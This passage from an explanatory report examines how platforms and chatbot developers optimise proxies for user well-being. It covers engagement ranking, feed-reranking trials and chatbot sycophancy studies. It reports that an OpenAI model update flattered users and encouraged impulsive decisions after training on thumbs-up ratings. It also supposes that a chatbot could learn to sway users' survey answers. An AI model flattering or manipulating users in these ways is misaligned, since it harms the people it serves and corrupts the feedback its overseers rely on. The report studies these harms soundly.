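Facebook's researchers found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt their feeds had got worse. Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. The change worked commercially, since it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily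 users.

By 2020 Facebook was protecting its proxy, meaningful social interactions, rather than the goal of well-being. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health information, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Stepanov said Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. It also cut the value of the angry reaction to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

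Hagey and Horwitz's account is good evidence that the formula encouraged angry posts, but they report no controlled test of users' well-being, so we can't tell from it how much worse anyone felt. Facebook also pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users directly. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. Twitter's algorithm predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. The table shows how its choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard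 deviations:

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, but users barely preferred the posts it chose overall and liked its political choices less. Addiction is another reason time spent is a poor guide to what people want. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, estimate from an experiment that it causes about a third of social media use.

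Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It made readers happier and less angry than the engagement feed did. It also contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Stated preferences are therefore a better proxy for satisfaction than engagement, but using them may do little for relations between political groups. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might get different results.

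### Changing feeds on purpose

Researchers can test a new ranking without a platform's help if volunteers install a browser extension that alters their feeds. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). The study had 1,256 participants, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. The effect was about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

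Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest test of this kind. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative ranked compassionate and well-reasoned posts higher and insults lower, and another added news from reliable sources. Across the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

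The alternatives had no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The alternatives that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes accounted for most of that decline. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

The study detected no effect on well-being, but there may still have been a small one. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the bank's repayment plan, detecting a change of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 17,400 people in each group, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. The polarisation result could also be due to chance. Stray and colleagues planned to test ten outcomes, and even if none had changed, the probability of at least one significant result would be about 40% (assuming the tests are independent). But the shift is close to the one Piccardi's team found,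 which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Other trials found no effect on polarisation. In experiments run with Meta's cooperation, giving people chronological feeds, removing reshares or showing them less from like-minded sources did not change their political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching away from it had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following accounts they had found through it. A company therefore can't assume that removing a ranking algorithm will undo its effects.

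The most surprising result is that hiding toxic social media content worsened users' mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 664 people used a browser extension for six weeks. For some of them, the extension hid posts and comments that software rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect.

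Loneliness increased too, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than from large accounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that hiding a friend's angry post also hides what people around the user care about. This is one fairly small trial, and Stray and colleagues found no harm to well-being when one of their five feeds moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them. But participants who had posts hidden from their feeds were no more likely than others to report that their experience had changed, so a company that asked them only whether they had noticed a difference would have missed the problem.

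### Chatbots that please their users

Chatbot developers also train on what people seem to like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which weakened the main signal that had kept *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement, in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the good test results and user feedback. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's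 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 Americans were assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The chatbot groups had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. After each conversation, people with the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than those with the neutral one. But at the end, they were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with other people, and the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. When another 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so letting users pick a style wouldn't solve the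 problem.

Short tests can mislead in a second way. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 2,028 British adults a chatbot to talk to every weekday for four weeks. They varied how much the model sought a relationship, for example by joking or claiming feelings. In the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder at the end of conversations, especially with relationship-seeking models. A month of use did not detectably improve their mental or social health. A developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people would go on liking a friendly model and would miss their growing attachment to it.

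Comparing heavy and light users doesn't settle whether chatbots cause harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which a team from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot. In the later version of the paper, the kind of chatbot made no significant difference, but people who chose to use theirs more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used their chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

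*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person, partly because they asked friends and colleagues for help instead. Their mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so an assistant can affect people's social lives without flattering them, and ratings of its answers wouldn't reveal this effect. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced what they reported.

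Systems designed for well-being can do some good. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to a well-being app had more positive feelings over six weeks than a control group, but the app didn't reduce negative feelings such as anxiety. The researchers could show this because they measured feelings directly in a randomised trial instead of inferring them from app use.

### What developers measure now

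After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. In October 2025 it published estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and that about the same share showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Anthropic analysed tens of thousands of conversations and, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, found that sycophancy is most common in advice about relationships.

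These figures describe only what models write and what users type, so they can't show whether people are better off than they would have been without the system. Showing that requires a comparison group. Of the trials of general chatbots above, only Fang's had a developer's staff among its authors.

### Objective, limit or periodic check

A company can use a measure of well-being in three ways:

| Use | Example | Main risk |
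|---|---|---|
| Objective: the system maximises it | Facebook's points, ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings | Optimisation finds the cases where the measure and well-being part |
| Limit: the system maximises something else but must not cross a line | A sycophancy test that can block a release | The measure misses some harms, and people learn to pass it narrowly |
| Periodic check: researchers measure well-being from time to time | A yearly randomised trial | Harm continues between checks, or nobody acts on the results |

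The evidence is weakest for using well-being as an objective. Facebook and OpenAI maximised proxies rather than a validated well-being scale, so their failures don't prove that maximising life satisfaction would fail. But surveys are too slow to train a system that changes weekly. A chatbot trained to raise its users' scores might also learn to influence their survey answers, if that were easier than improving their lives.

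Using a measure as a limit puts less pressure on it than optimising for it does. In the invented feed, suppose the company still ranks posts by comments but excludes any that most surveyed readers say they would rather not see. This removes the two quarrels and raises the average value of the top five posts from 1.2 to 4. Limits work best for specific behaviour that a company can test before release, such as sycophancy. They don't help with harms that nobody has thought of, and a limit on toxic posts could have made people more anxious.

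Periodic checks can find such surprises, as the toxicity trial did, because the system is not optimised to maximise their results. They also fit Ruan and colleagues' proposal to treat falling well-being as an early warning. But Facebook's researchers warned of problems for years before the company made some of the changes they wanted, so the consequences of a bad result need to be decided in advance.

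On balance, the evidence favours periodic randomised checks that can stop a change, with limits on known harms in between. It is indirect, since nobody has compared the three approaches in a single trial. A requirement for a chatbot might read:

> Before releasing a major update, the company shall give it to a random half of a group of volunteers for four weeks while the other half keeps the old version. It shall collect at least 2,500 survey responses from each half. Whatever the update's effect on use or ratings, the company shall release it only if the 95% interval for the difference in loneliness excludes an increase of 0.1 standard deviations or more.

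An update with no effect on loneliness would pass about 94% of the time, and one that raised it by 0.1 standard deviations would pass 2.5% of the time. Four weeks may still be too short to detect effects that build up over years.

### How far this carries to lending and welfare

We can infer little from the sizes of these effects about loans or benefits, where one decision can change a person's life for years, but the mechanism is more likely to apply. A bank that maximised applicants' satisfaction on the day of the decision would approve almost everyone. Marta would have rated her loan positively that day, even though her food stall would have failed within a year.

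But well-being is harder to check in these decision systems than in social media feeds. A social media company can compare two feeds within weeks, while a bank waits a year or more to see which borrowers fall behind on their payments. People who need welfare can't leave as users of a feed can, so a city can't rely on falling use to show that it is treating them badly. An average can also hide severe harm to a few people, which matters more when a system decides whom to investigate than when it ranks posts.

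There may also be too few people for a trial. At the pace of Amsterdam's pilot, a trial with 2,500 people in each group would take more than nine months even if everyone answered the survey. A city of that size would have to rely mainly on limits it can check from its own records, such as the share of applicants it wrongly investigates.
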